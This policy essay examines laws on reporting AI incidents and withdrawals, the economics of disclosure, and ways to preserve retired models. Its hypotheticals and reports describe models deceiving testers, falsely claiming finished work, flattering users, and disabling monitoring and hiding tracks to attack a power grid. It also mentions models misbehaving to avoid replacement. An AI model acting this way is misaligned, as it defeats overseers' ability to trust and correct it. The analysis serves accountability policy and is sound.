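ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) points out that a company must report an incident involving critical infrastructure on reasonable suspicion, without waiting for proof. Signatories must keep their incident records for at least five years and their technical documentation for ten years after release. Like the American laws, the code does not require them to keep a retired model's weights in working order.

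These categories are much broader than the American ones. A single death can be enough, and the cybersecurity category, also listed in BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, has no minimum number of victims. The attack on Hugging Face therefore fits the EU code better than SB 53. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market when it took part in the attack, although the main model involved was not.

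### The EU rules on withdrawal

Article 20 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring a developer to explain a withdrawal. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform its distributors and, where relevant, the organizations that use the system. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes with any user who reported the problem, then tell the authorities what was wrong and how it responded.

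If a company discovered that its hiring software unlawfully rejects older applicants, Article 20 would require it to tell the authorities and the employers using the software. It could not simply switch the software off and cite falling demand, though it might not have to tell the public about the problem.

Article 20 doesn't apply yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed most of the high-risk rules through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, Regulation 2026/1744 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The rules for uses such as hiring now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into certain regulated products start in 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Even then, the rules usually won't cover an ordinary chatbot.

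Article 93 already applies to general-purpose models. It allows the Commission to request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission may first hold talks with the provider and make any resulting promises binding. A provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

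The AI Act defines withdrawal narrowly, as preventing further supply of an AI system, whereas a recall includes disabling copies that customers already have. The distinction matters little for a hosted model, and even a recall would leave downloaded copies of an open-weight model in use.

EU law can also force a developer to remove a feature. Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The ban would now cover Grok's image tools if they behaved as they did in January 2026, whether or not bad publicity gave xAI a reason to restrict them.

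### The three laws compared

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 | In force for general-purpose models; most high-risk rules start in 2027 or 2028 |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations, with a link to New York | Systemic-risk duties presumed over 10^25 operations |
| Published at release | Uses and restrictions; large developers add risk summaries | Same | Summary of training content; the risk report goes to the AI Office |
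| Reportable incidents | Four narrow kinds | Same four | Serious harm, including a single death or a major cyber breach |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Records | Unredacted documents, 5 years | Same | Incident records, 5 years; technical documents, 10 years |

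### Federal bills

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most powerful models to take part in a Department of Energy testing program, and would forbid them to release a model if they didn't. Testers would assess how likely a model was to cause an incident such as a loss of control. Because the bill focuses on the period before release, it would reveal little about why a developer later withdrew a model. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by January 3, 2027.

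California's SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. California and New York can also let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's own if it is at least as strict, though New York would still receive a copy of each report.

### Three invented events

In these examples, the developer is a large company that has signed the EU code and sells its models in California, New York and Europe. New York's rules are treated as already in force.

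If a chatbot posts racist jokes and the company takes it offline, the company doesn't have to report this in California or New York, because nobody has died or been injured and the chatbot hasn't evaded its developer's controls. In the EU, a few offensive jokes probably don't amount to a serious incident, but the company might have to report the chatbot if its output broke laws against discrimination. If the company later releases a substantially modified version of the model, California and New York both require it to publish a new report. That report must describe intended uses and restrictions, but it doesn't have to mention the jokes.

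**A model deceives its testers, and the company cancels it before release.** No release report is due. Whether the deception is a reportable incident in the two states depends on the details:

- If the model lied in a test designed to make it lie, the company need not report it.
- If it falsely told staff that it had finished a coding task, the company probably need not report that either, since the lie shows no clear link to a catastrophic risk. OpenAI's description of GPT-6.1 Astra is closest to this example.
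- If it disabled a monitoring program during ordinary work and hid its tracks so that it could attack a power grid, the company would almost certainly have to report it, even if staff stopped the attack in time.

In the last example, the developer would have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York. If it had used the model internally and assessed the catastrophic risks of doing so, it would also have to summarize that assessment in its next confidential report to each state, normally sent every three months. If the company stayed silent about a specific and substantial danger to the public, SB 53 would protect an employee responsible for addressing such risks from retaliation for telling California's attorney general.

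The EU code would require an incident report only if the deception had led to one of the listed harms. The Commission may still have known that the model existed. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10^25 threshold, which can happen before training ends. This notice concerns the model's size, and the company would not have to explain why it cancelled the model.

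**A developer retires an old model while families are suing over suicides.** None of the laws treats the retirement as an incident. California and New York probably wouldn't require a report of the deaths either. Even if the chatbot encouraged the suicides, as the families allege, its developer hasn't necessarily lost control of it, and the number of deaths is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. An older model may also have been trained with too little computing power for the laws to cover it.

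The EU code is stricter here. A company that thinks its model probably contributed to a person's death must report this within ten days, so the AI Office could learn of a death long before the company retires the model. But if the company released the model before August 2, 2025, it doesn't have to comply until August 2027, and it may have retired the model by then. The lawsuits could still oblige it to preserve evidence, but these laws don't.

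| Event | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Racist jokes; chatbot pulled | No report | Probably no report |
| Deceptive model cancelled | Report only if it evaded controls outside a test for this and showed greater catastrophic risk | No incident report unless it caused a listed harm |
| Old model retired during lawsuits | No report | No report of the retirement; possibly one for each death |

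### When the government orders a shutdown

Government action can also lead a developer to withdraw a model. On June 12, 2026, a US export-control directive led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers. Access returned about two weeks later.

Export controls limit which foreign countries, companies and people may receive a technology. US law allows the government to impose them for reasons of national security and foreign policy, so it doesn't have to find that a model has lied or caused harm. Arnold and Llerena cite the official response to Mythos as a sign that the federal government, rather than the states, will lead on serious national security concerns.

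Although the rule was about foreigners, American customers also lost access, possibly because US law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. A provider that doesn't know every user's nationality may have no quick way to comply except to turn the model off for everyone.

The suspension disrupted outside researchers' work as much as a voluntary one would have, since they could query neither model until access returned. SB 53 did not require Anthropic to report the suspension, because a government order is not a critical safety incident. Anthropic would have had to publish a new report when it restored the models only if it had substantially modified them. The government also had little legal obligation to explain the order publicly, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual rules on public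 notice and court review.

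## Should developers have to explain a withdrawal?

There is a good case for making developers explain why they withdrew a model the public had been using, provided they can keep dangerous details and genuine trade secrets out of the published version. The case is weaker for models that nobody outside the company ever used. Current AI laws rarely require an explanation in either situation. US regulators have long dealt with similar questions about faulty consumer products and withdrawn drugs, but both systems would need changes to work for AI.

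### The case for disclosure and the objections to it

The argument for requiring developers to explain a withdrawal is that the same behavior may reappear in another model, the withdrawn model may already have affected people, and outsiders can't check a fix without knowing what was wrong.

Faults often reappear because developers reuse data and training methods, and their rivals use similar ones. OpenAI's disclosure that thumbs-up ratings had probably made GPT-4o more flattering was useful to every company that trains on such ratings. Microsoft never described the vulnerability in Tay, so other chatbot makers could not look for it in their own products.

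However, attackers can read an explanation too. If another company's chatbot had shared Tay's vulnerability, a full description would have shown people how to attack it. A description helps attackers only if some running model still has the fault, which is also when disclosure is most useful. A developer can safely describe flattery or misreported work in full immediately. If the fault lets people get past safeguards, the developer can warn other companies privately first and publish the details later.

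People may also have relied on a model without knowing it was faulty. If a medical chatbot recommended excessive doses for a month, switching it off protects future users but does not warn a parent who wrote down its advice. An employer who rejected applicants because of a biased model's scores needs to know which scores to reconsider.

Developers can object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or give plaintiffs evidence against them. Trade secrets are the smaller problem, since users need to know what the model got wrong and when, but rarely how it was trained. The legal risk may be why OpenAI wrote so little when it retired GPT-4o. A law could reduce that risk by stating that a report is not an admission of fault, or by preventing plaintiffs from using the report in court. It should not protect the underlying test results, because a developer could then hide evidence from injured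 people by attaching it to a report. The report should describe patterns of behavior and leave out individual conversations, which could identify users.

Finally, outsiders need to know what the fault was to test the fix. Journalists could check X's fix for Grok because they knew it was supposed to stop Grok from undressing real people. If X had only promised to make Grok safer, they would have had nothing specific to test.

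The objection to a duty to explain withdrawals is that it would punish caution. Suppose two companies discover that their chatbots sometimes encourage self-harm. One withdraws its chatbot and has to publish an embarrassing notice, while the other leaves its chatbot running and publishes nothing. The rule would give both companies a reason to do nothing, or to describe a withdrawal as routine. It might also make them less willing to invite outside investigators, which METR worried about after the Hugging Face attack. Lawmakers could avoid much of this by making developers report any serious fault they know about, whether or not they withdraw the model. Both companies would then have to report, and the second would also have to explain why its chatbot was still running.

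### Would developers disclose enough without a law?

Economic theory offers a strong argument that a ban on lying could be enough. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and cannot lie about it, but may say nothing. A buyer should then assume that an unlabeled box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three." A label that reads "at least six" must mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said so. The seller therefore does best by stating the exact number. Grossman showed that this holds even for a monopolist whose customers will never buy from it again.

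*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached a similar result for a salesman who can hide evidence but not falsify it. A buyer who can tell when the salesman is withholding something should respond with "extreme skepticism" and assume it is very unfavorable. The salesman's best reply is therefore to reveal everything.

Economists call this process unraveling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, employers will assume that the rest average 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then gains by revealing their grades, which lowers the average of the remaining students to 2.45. The process repeats until nobody benefits from staying silent.

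If AI companies behaved like this, the public would assume the worst about every unexplained withdrawal, and any developer with a better explanation would quickly give it. In practice, sellers often stay silent, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) treats the reasons for their silence as one of the main theoretical questions in this field.

One answer, from Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), is that outsiders may not know whether a company has any evidence to disclose. In April 2025, OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, so it had no bad result to disclose. Another company might have run such a test, got a terrible result and kept quiet. Outsiders could not have told the two companies apart, so the second would have benefited from their doubt.

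### A worked example

Suppose new models' honesty scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. Each developer has a probability q of holding test results that reveal its model's exact score. A developer with results can publish them or stay silent. No developer can fake results, and one without results cannot prove that it has none.

Let x be the score that outsiders assume when a developer says nothing. A developer with results publishes them if the score is above x, and otherwise does better by staying silent. The silent group therefore consists of developers without results (a share of 1 − q, with an average score of 1/2) and developers hiding scores below x (a share of qx, with an average of x/2). Outsiders should assume the average of the whole group:

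x = [(1 − q)/2 + qx²/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + qx]

Rearranging gives:

qx²/2 + (1 − q)x − (1 − q)/2 = 0

The solution depends only on q:

| Developers with test results (q) | Scores they hide | Share of all developers hiding a result | Share of all developers staying silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 0.41 | 21% | 71% |
| 75% | Below 0.33 | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | Below 0.24 | 22% | 32% |
| 99% | Below 0.09 | 9% | 10% |

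A duty to test models and record the results would lead more developers to publish their results, even if they could still choose what to publish. As testing becomes more common, publishing nothing looks more suspicious, so developers with mediocre scores start to publish them.

A duty to test would help, but it has to cover nearly every developer, and it can't fully replace a duty to disclose. When the share of developers with results rises from 50 to 90 percent, the share of all developers hiding a result stays at about a fifth, because more of them have something to hide. The scores that remain hidden are also the worst ones, which the public most needs to see.

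The example makes several assumptions that real companies and users may not satisfy:

- **Outsiders know q and draw the right conclusion from silence.** Many users never notice that a model has gone, let alone work out what this implies.
- **Whether a developer has results is unrelated to its model's quality.** In reality, a developer that suspects a bad score may decide not to test.
- **One number captures quality.** A developer can publish its good scores on math and leave out its bad ones on honesty.
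- **The developer cares only about what people think of this model today.** A company that will release another model next month may want a reputation for candor. Smith notes that managers often do reveal bad news, possibly for this reason or because they fear being sued for withholding it.
- **Disclosure is free.** Dye studied information whose release would change a company's share price but not its future earnings. A lawsuit could easily reduce an AI developer's earnings.

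Costs can keep a company silent even if everyone knows that it has results. Suppose, on the same scale from 0 to 1, that publishing costs a developer as much as a 0.1-point drop in outsiders' estimate of quality. The formula Smith gives for costly disclosure implies that the developer will hide every score below 0.2. He considers costs the more likely explanation for silence when managers clearly have the information.

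The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra fits this explanation better than Dye's, because OpenAI evidently had some basis for calling the model less honest. A duty to disclose could have made OpenAI publish the scores, which a duty to test would not have done, and legal protection would have made publishing them less risky.

### How companies report defective products

US law requires anyone who makes, imports, distributes or sells consumer products to report dangerous defects to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), even if nobody has been hurt. According to the CPSC, a company must report within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information. The agency's staff advise companies, "when in doubt, report," but a company that is unsure whether its information qualifies can investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days.

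The CPSC's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) deal with several problems that AI developers would also face. A company must report a defect even if it can't explain it, as when a garage fan fails to switch on at dangerous carbon monoxide levels and nobody knows why. This rule would suit language models, whose developers often can't say why a behavior appeared. The CPSC also assumes that a company knows whatever a reasonable investigation would have revealed, so refusing to look doesn't remove the duty to report. A company can also deny in its report that the product is defective.

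The rules also distinguish a defect from a useful but dangerous property. A sharp knife can injure people, but it is not defective, because it has to be sharp to work. By the same reasoning, skill at finding security flaws would not by itself make a model defective, but a habit of lying about finished work would.

The public often never sees these reports. The U.S. Code's *Public disclosure of information* generally lets the CPSC publish a defect report only if it has filed a complaint, accepted a settlement, found that public safety requires publication or obtained the company's consent, unless the product appears to break a safety rule. Before naming a company, the CPSC normally has to give it 15 days' notice and a chance to comment. The law also protects trade secrets. Separate reports that manufacturers must file about certain lawsuits get stronger protection, and injured customers cannot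 subpoena them.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argues in *Delay and Secrecy* (2019) that companies use the confidentiality rules to delay safety information rather than to correct mistakes. There is some case for checking reports before releasing them, since the CPSC decides that many require no corrective action. But a delay is hard to justify while people are still using a dangerous product.

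The system does punish companies that fail to report. In 2025, the CPSC obtained a guilty plea from a company that had not reported portable air conditioners linked to more than 40 fires and one death. But the system may also discourage some companies from coming forward. LexBlog's *Second Up to Bat at ICPHSO and Swinging Hard* (2026) warns that the agency now checks every recall for late reporting, including those in its Fast Track program, which used to receive less scrutiny. Officially, the staff count prompt reporting in a company's favor, but a company that needed two months to understand a problem might still regret drawing attention to it. AI developers would often face this risk, because it is hard to say on which day a few strange conversations became a known fault.

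A reporting duty also depends on a working regulator. In 2025, the CPSC's members voted to delegate almost all of its authority to the chairman to get around the loss of a quorum. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), no court had ruled on whether this was legal as of April 2026.

The comparison with AI fails in a few places. A developer can switch off a hosted model for everyone at once, so users don't need a notice to stop using it, as the owner of a dangerous heater does. A notice about a hosted model is mainly useful for dealing with its past answers. The CPSC's rules deal with injuries, so they offer little guidance on a model that invents criminal records or ranks job applicants unfairly. A model's fault may also appear in only one conversation in a thousand and depend on the wording of the question. Lawmakers would have to decide how frequent and how serious a fault must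 be before a developer has to report it.

### How the FDA explains drug withdrawals

By contrast, when a company voluntarily stops selling a drug, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may itself determine whether the reason was safety or effectiveness. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of reasons for voluntary withdrawal of a listed drug* requires the agency to do so before it approves a generic copy of the drug, if it has already approved one, or when anyone petitions for an answer. Petitioners must submit whatever evidence they have about the reason.

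If the FDA concludes that a drug was withdrawn for safety or effectiveness reasons, it publishes its finding in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and removes the drug from its list of approved drugs. It can also begin proceedings to suspend generic copies. If new evidence suggests otherwise, it can put the drug back on the list.

Under a similar system for AI, the public would not have to rely on the developer's explanation. Someone like Robby Starbuck, who says Google's products defamed him, could have asked the regulator why Google removed Gemma from AI Studio.

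The FDA can usually decide without establishing what the company's executives were thinking, because it can examine its own files and the evidence on side effects. In 2013, it found that Purdue Pharma had withdrawn the original form of the painkiller OxyContin for reasons of safety or effectiveness. Purdue had replaced the old tablets with ones harder to crush and inject. The finding kept generic copies of the old tablets off the market, which also protected Purdue's sales. A finding about safety can therefore be useful and correct even if the company also had a commercial motive.

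However, the FDA starts with much more information than an AI regulator would. It approved the drug, so it already has the clinical trial results. No US agency approves language models before release or holds comparable files on them. An AI regulator would have to get test results from the developer, which again is possible only if the developer recorded them.

Generic manufacturers also give the FDA a steady reason to investigate, because they want to sell copies of old drugs. Rivals can't copy a closed model in the same way, so fewer people would have a commercial reason to petition. The comparison works better for open-weight models. Many people still have copies of Gemma 3, and they would know to be careful with it if an investigation found that Google had removed it from AI Studio for safety reasons.

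The FDA's finding also groups safety with effectiveness, so a similar finding about an AI model would be basically the same whether the model endangered its users or just worked badly. The rule covers only drugs that the FDA has approved and listed, and an equivalent rule for released AI models would not have covered GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Public notice, confidential report or delayed publication?

**A public notice** would help the most people. Users could recheck the model's advice, researchers could test its successor, and rival developers could look for the same fault. A notice can work even if few users read it. The Regulatory Review, an online publication about regulation, points out that sellers can no longer claim ignorance of a problem once disclosure is mandatory. When carmakers had to disclose how easily their SUVs rolled over, they measured the risk and adopted industry standards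 to reduce it. Death rates fell at poorly rated dialysis centers after Medicare published its ratings. This is weaker evidence, because some centers may have been rated after an unusually bad year and would have improved anyway.

A public notice also has drawbacks. The company's lawyers will edit it, so it may be too vague to use. If the company has to publish within days, it may get the cause wrong. OpenAI described even its long explanation of the GPT-4o rollback as an early assessment.

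**A confidential report to a regulator** can include transcripts, full test results and details of an attack. If several companies reported the same fault, the regulator could warn the others. But everyone else would have to trust that the regulator had read and understood the reports. Past users would learn nothing unless the regulator told them, and independent researchers could not check its conclusions.

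**Delayed publication** is a compromise that security researchers already use. They commonly tell a software company about a flaw and give it a set period, often 90 days, to fix it before they publish. This would work well for tricks that bypass a model's safeguards, but it would be too slow for someone who had received dangerous medical advice. Ninety days is also a long time in AI development, where a successor can arrive within weeks, and companies might ask for one extension after another.

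A combination would avoid the worst of these problems. The developer would publish a short notice when it withdrew a released model and send a fuller report to a regulator within a few weeks. After a fixed period, the regulator would publish that report without trade secrets or instructions for misuse. A developer that wanted to delay publication further would have to show which specific danger remained.

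For a scheduled retirement, the developer would only have to add one sentence stating whether it knew of any serious unresolved fault in the model. If it did, the full duty to explain would apply. Without this requirement, a company could avoid the rule by waiting a few months and calling the withdrawal a retirement.

Models cancelled before release need a lighter rule. Developers abandon many experimental models, and a public notice for each one would make the important cases hard to find. A confidential report would be reasonable if employees had used the model for real work or if a released model might have the same fault. GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have met the second condition, since OpenAI had just released other models in the same family.

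### What a useful notice would contain

The CPSC's list of what belongs in a full defect report is a good starting point, because most of its items have an obvious equivalent for AI models.

| In a product-defect report | In a notice about an AI model |
|---|---|
| Model numbers, serial numbers and date codes | Exact snapshots and the dates they were in service |
| The nature of the defect, with test results | The behavior, how often it occurred and in which test |
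| The possible injury | Who may have been affected, and what they should check |
| When and how the company learned of the defect | The same, including complaints and warnings from staff |
| How many units exist and who has them | How many people used the model, and where it is still available |
| Changes made to correct the defect and prevent a repeat | Changes to training, prompts or filters, with test results from before and after |
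| What the company has told buyers | What it has told users and business customers |

Besides covering the items on the CPSC's list, an AI developer should use the notice to name the other models it checked for the same fault and to state whether it has kept a working copy of the withdrawn one. It should also list the kinds of information it has left out, with a reason for each, so that readers don't take an omission to mean that it found no problem.

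All this can fit into a short text. Here is an invented notice for an invented medical chatbot:

> On March 3 we withdrew MedChat 2.1, in service since January 20, from our app and API. In 14 of 2,000 test conversations about children's medicines, it recommended more than the maximum dose. Version 2.0 did so once. A pharmacist alerted us on February 27. We do not yet know the cause. About 60,000 people asked version 2.1 about children's medicines. If you did, please check the dose with a pharmacist. We have restored version 2.0 and kept a copy of 2.1. MedChat Mini has the same fault, so we have switched off its medical answers. We will publish our test questions on April 3, after checking them for patients' personal details.

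A parent would know what to do after reading this notice, and a researcher could compare version 2.2 with the published error rates when it came out. The company would have revealed nothing about how it trains its models, but it would have given a plaintiff's lawyer the date it first heard of the problem. Its own lawyers would probably want to remove that sentence most.

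## How could withdrawn models stay open to inspection?

A developer can keep a withdrawn model open to inspection by running it for outsiders on request, handing its weights to an archive or publishing them. Developers do this for few of the hosted models they retire. Anthropic has kept one retired model, Claude Opus 3, available to the public, and xAI has published the weights of two old versions of Grok.

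### Anthropic's promise and Claude Opus 3

Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers future models that Anthropic's staff use significantly, even if the company never releases them. It would not cover a model that the company only tested and then cancelled.

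Anthropic also promised to write a report on each model it retires and to interview the model about its development and use. Staff ask about the model's preferences for future models, but they don't promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardize the interviews and to help users who had come to value a particular model, and Anthropic did both.

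These interviews are unlikely to tell outsiders much about a model's faults. Anthropic's staff choose the questions, and the company promised to preserve the reports but did not promise to publish them. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz quotes a critic who wants outsiders to conduct some of the interviews because recent Claude models are more reserved with Anthropic's employees.

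Anthropic gave four reasons for its promise: to reduce the risk that models misbehave to avoid being replaced, to help users who value old models, to allow research on them, and to take into account the possibility that models have interests. It didn't mention accountability to outsiders. People can support the policy without accepting all four reasons. Mowshowitz quotes Willison, who called the concern for models' welfare "bizarre science fiction" but fully supported archiving the weights.

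Anthropic retired Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but kept it in the Claude app for all paid subscribers. API customers can apply to use it, and the company intends to approve requests liberally, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic also gave the model a newsletter, where it would write weekly essays for at least three months.

Anthropic did not promise to do the same for other models. By the end of November, it had retired seven more, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its list of retirements doesn't mention special access to any of them, though it doesn't mention the access to Opus 3 either. Anthropic writes that it hopes to make past models public again "at some point".

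Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many users loved it, researchers found it interesting, and it was the company's best-aligned model at release. Investigators would more often want a model that had behaved badly.

### Stored weights and usable models

Storing a model is easy. The weights of Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model, take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*) and would fit on a single hard disk. But if a developer keeps a withdrawn model's weights on its own disk, nobody outside the company can learn anything from them.

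*AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) describes a collection of English and Czech texts written by language models. The project missed its chance to include the original GPT-3, which the paper calls "probably lost forever". OpenAI may well still have the weights, but the researchers can't generate new text with the model. They now concentrate on hosted models while those are still running, and mostly leave out open-weight models, which they can archive whole and run later.

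A restored model may also behave slightly differently from the original. According to *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses*, an exact rerun can depend on the software, the hardware and the settings that control how the model picks its words. In the October 2026 version of its API, Anthropic removed one such setting, temperature, which controls how random the answers are. A researcher repeating an experiment that used this setting would need an older version of the API as well as the old model.

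### What OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI do

OpenAI doesn't promise in its deprecation policy to keep any weights, though some customers may be able to buy continued access after a shutdown. Researchers had to apply to keep using Codex in 2023. OpenAI decided who qualified, and access would last only "for a limited period of time", AI Snake Oil reported.

Google and Meta publish the weights of their Gemma and Llama models from the start, so other people can preserve these models without the companies' help. Many copies in circulation are altered. Tom's Guide mentions thousands of community variants and versions shrunk to run on a laptop, so an investigator would have to check that a copy matched the original files. Google doesn't publish the weights of its Gemini models, so only Google can preserve them.

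xAI has gone furthest in publishing models that it used to keep to itself. It released Grok 1 in 2024 and Grok 2.5, its top model of 2024, in August 2025. The license allows free research but forbids using the model to train other large AI models, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. Elon Musk said at the time that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. He repeated the promise in February 2026, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026), but no release appears to have followed by early December.

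Grok 3's weights would be more useful for oversight than those xAI has published. Grok 3 was probably the model behind Grok's public account in July 2025, when the account praised Hitler and xAI said the underlying model was not at fault. Outsiders could test that explanation if they had the weights and the faulty instructions.

### Johnson and Obradovich's proposals

In *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history* (Nature Communications, 2024), Tim Johnson and Nick Obradovich accept that developers have a reasonable interest in restricting old models. They want developers and policymakers to balance this interest against the value of preserving the technology and of comparing versions in research.

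Declan Chidlow summarizes Johnson and Obradovich's proposals on vale.rocks. Lawmakers could make sure that developers "do not face penalties for providing ongoing access to outdated models". Developers would start up an old model on request, and users would pay for the computing and monitoring. Johnson and Obradovich expected the price to deter people without a good reason to use the model. They also suggested that a public body or another third party could host many old models more cheaply, or that developers could publish the weights.

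Chidlow considers these suggestions reasonable but unrealistic. Developers would gain nothing by reopening models that might embarrass them, and could turn away a journalist working on an exposé. He doubts that enough people would pay to support a third-party host. He thinks publishing the weights would preserve models best, but could help rivals if newer models still rely on the same techniques.

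His point about incentives is a good argument for a legal duty, since few companies will volunteer access to their worst models. Price is also a poor way to screen users, because a criminal gang may be able to pay more easily than a graduate student can.

Others have since called for preservation too. In *Preserving AI*, Wiegert (2025) repeats Thomas Padilla's warning to archivists that future scholars may be unable to understand how AI shaped society. Dong and colleagues recommend public investment in lasting access to models. They also want every paper that uses a hosted model to include a plan for the model's retirement. Researchers could release the raw outputs, name an open-weight substitute and report how it performed, or state that nobody will be able to repeat the experiment exactly. These plans don't need the developer's permission, but they preserve the evidence for a paper rather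 than the model.

### Four ways to provide access

| Arrangement | Who can test what | Who pays | Who can refuse | Remaining security risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow paid API | Paying customers can send prompts and read answers | Users | The developer | Customers could misuse the model through prompts |
| Vetted researchers | Approved people can test what the developer allows, perhaps including versions without safeguards | The developer or research funders | The developer, or an independent panel | An approved researcher could be careless or dishonest |
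| Deposit with a third party | People the archive admits can test anything the weights allow | The archive's funders, users or a levy on developers | The archive, under published rules | Thieves have a second place to steal the weights |
| Public release | Anyone with suitable hardware can test, alter or retrain the model | Users | Nobody | Anyone can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies |

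A slow paid API would be enough for many audits. In the hypothetical study of hiring software, researchers could have tested new names and an employer's instructions on the retired model by sending prompts, even if the answers took a week. But prompts don't let researchers examine a model's internal calculations. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that closed models are generally unsuitable for that kind of work, and for evaluating and comparing models, partly because their developers disclose too little about them. Reopening an old API would not fix this unless the developer also explained what it had been running.

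Vetting researchers allows deeper tests, such as querying a model without its usual safeguards. But a developer that does the vetting itself can favor friendly researchers. Dong and colleagues complain that access to unfiltered models is still limited to large corporations. An independent panel could choose the researchers instead, and the developer would have to give the panel a specific reason for rejecting anyone.

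Software companies already use escrow, in which a supplier leaves its source code with a neutral firm that gives it to customers if the supplier goes out of business. Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights lasts only as long as the company does, and a similar deposit would close that gap. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic could commit to passing the weights to someone else if it closes.

An archive would have to check that it had received the right model. Before the developer withdrew the public version, the archive could save that version's answers to a few hundred prompts, then compare them with answers from the deposited weights. The deposit should also include the system prompts and filters. The archive would have to obey its own government, so an order like the one that suspended Claude Fable 5 could close the archive.

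Public release is the only arrangement under which nobody can refuse a critic access to a model. Mowshowitz thinks it is unreasonable to ask Anthropic to release its old models, because they contain trade secrets, and he quotes the AI commentator Janus making the same point. Trade secrets lose value with age, so the objection is weaker for a model several generations old. Public release doesn't guarantee preservation, because someone still has to keep a copy and pay for the computers to run it. The copy of xAI's *Grok 2* in a catalog for Dell's servers is already marked as deprecated, with a notice that it may be removed.

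For an ordinary chatbot, it would probably be best for the developer to deposit the weights with an archive at release, and for the archive to run a slow API after the model is withdrawn. The developer could not then turn away a journalist, and strangers would not get the weights.

### What would access cost?

Anthropic says it can't keep every old model public because the cost "scales roughly linearly" with the number of models it serves. Whether this is true depends on what counts as "serving" a model.

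Suppose that an accelerator, the kind of chip that runs large models, costs $3 an hour to rent, and that storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month. The hourly price is a round number. Real prices depend on the chip and the contract, and the rental costs below would rise or fall with them.

Running Grok 2.5 requires eight accelerators with at least 40 gigabytes of memory each, according to Techzine's *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source*. Its files take up about 500 gigabytes, so it fits on eight 40-gigabyte accelerators only if the software rounds the weights, which can slightly change the answers. A model the size of Kimi K3 would need about 24 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each. Its weights would fill 1,560 of the 1,920 gigabytes, leaving the rest as working memory.

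| Yearly cost | Grok 2.5 (8 accelerators) | Model the size of Kimi K3 (24 accelerators) |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the weights | $120 | About $370 |
| Running the model three days a month | About $21,000 | About $62,000 |
| Keeping the model ready all year | About $210,000 | About $631,000 |

For N models of the larger size, the two ways of providing access cost:

always ready = N × 24 accelerators × $3 × 8,760 hours

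on request = total hours of use × 24 accelerators × $3 + N × $370 for storage

Anthropic's claim is correct for models that are always ready. Ten of them would cost ten times as much as one, about $6.3 million a year. If ten models each ran for three days a month, they could take turns on the same 24 accelerators for about $626,000 a year including storage, slightly less than keeping one model always ready. If researchers wanted only three days a month in total, letting them choose from ten models instead of one would add about $3,400 a year in storage.

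Starting a withdrawn model would take little time or money. At one gigabyte per second, a 1.56-terabyte model would load in 26 minutes, and the accelerators would cost about $31 for that time.

Staff time is harder to avoid. Mowshowitz points out that engineers must keep each old model compatible with changing systems, and admits he doesn't know even roughly what this costs. If an engineer who costs the company $400,000 a year spent one month a year on each model, that would add about $33,000 a year per model. This cost does grow with the number of models, however rarely anyone uses them. An archive could reduce it by preserving the old software along with the weights and running both on computers cut off from the internet, where missing security updates matter less.

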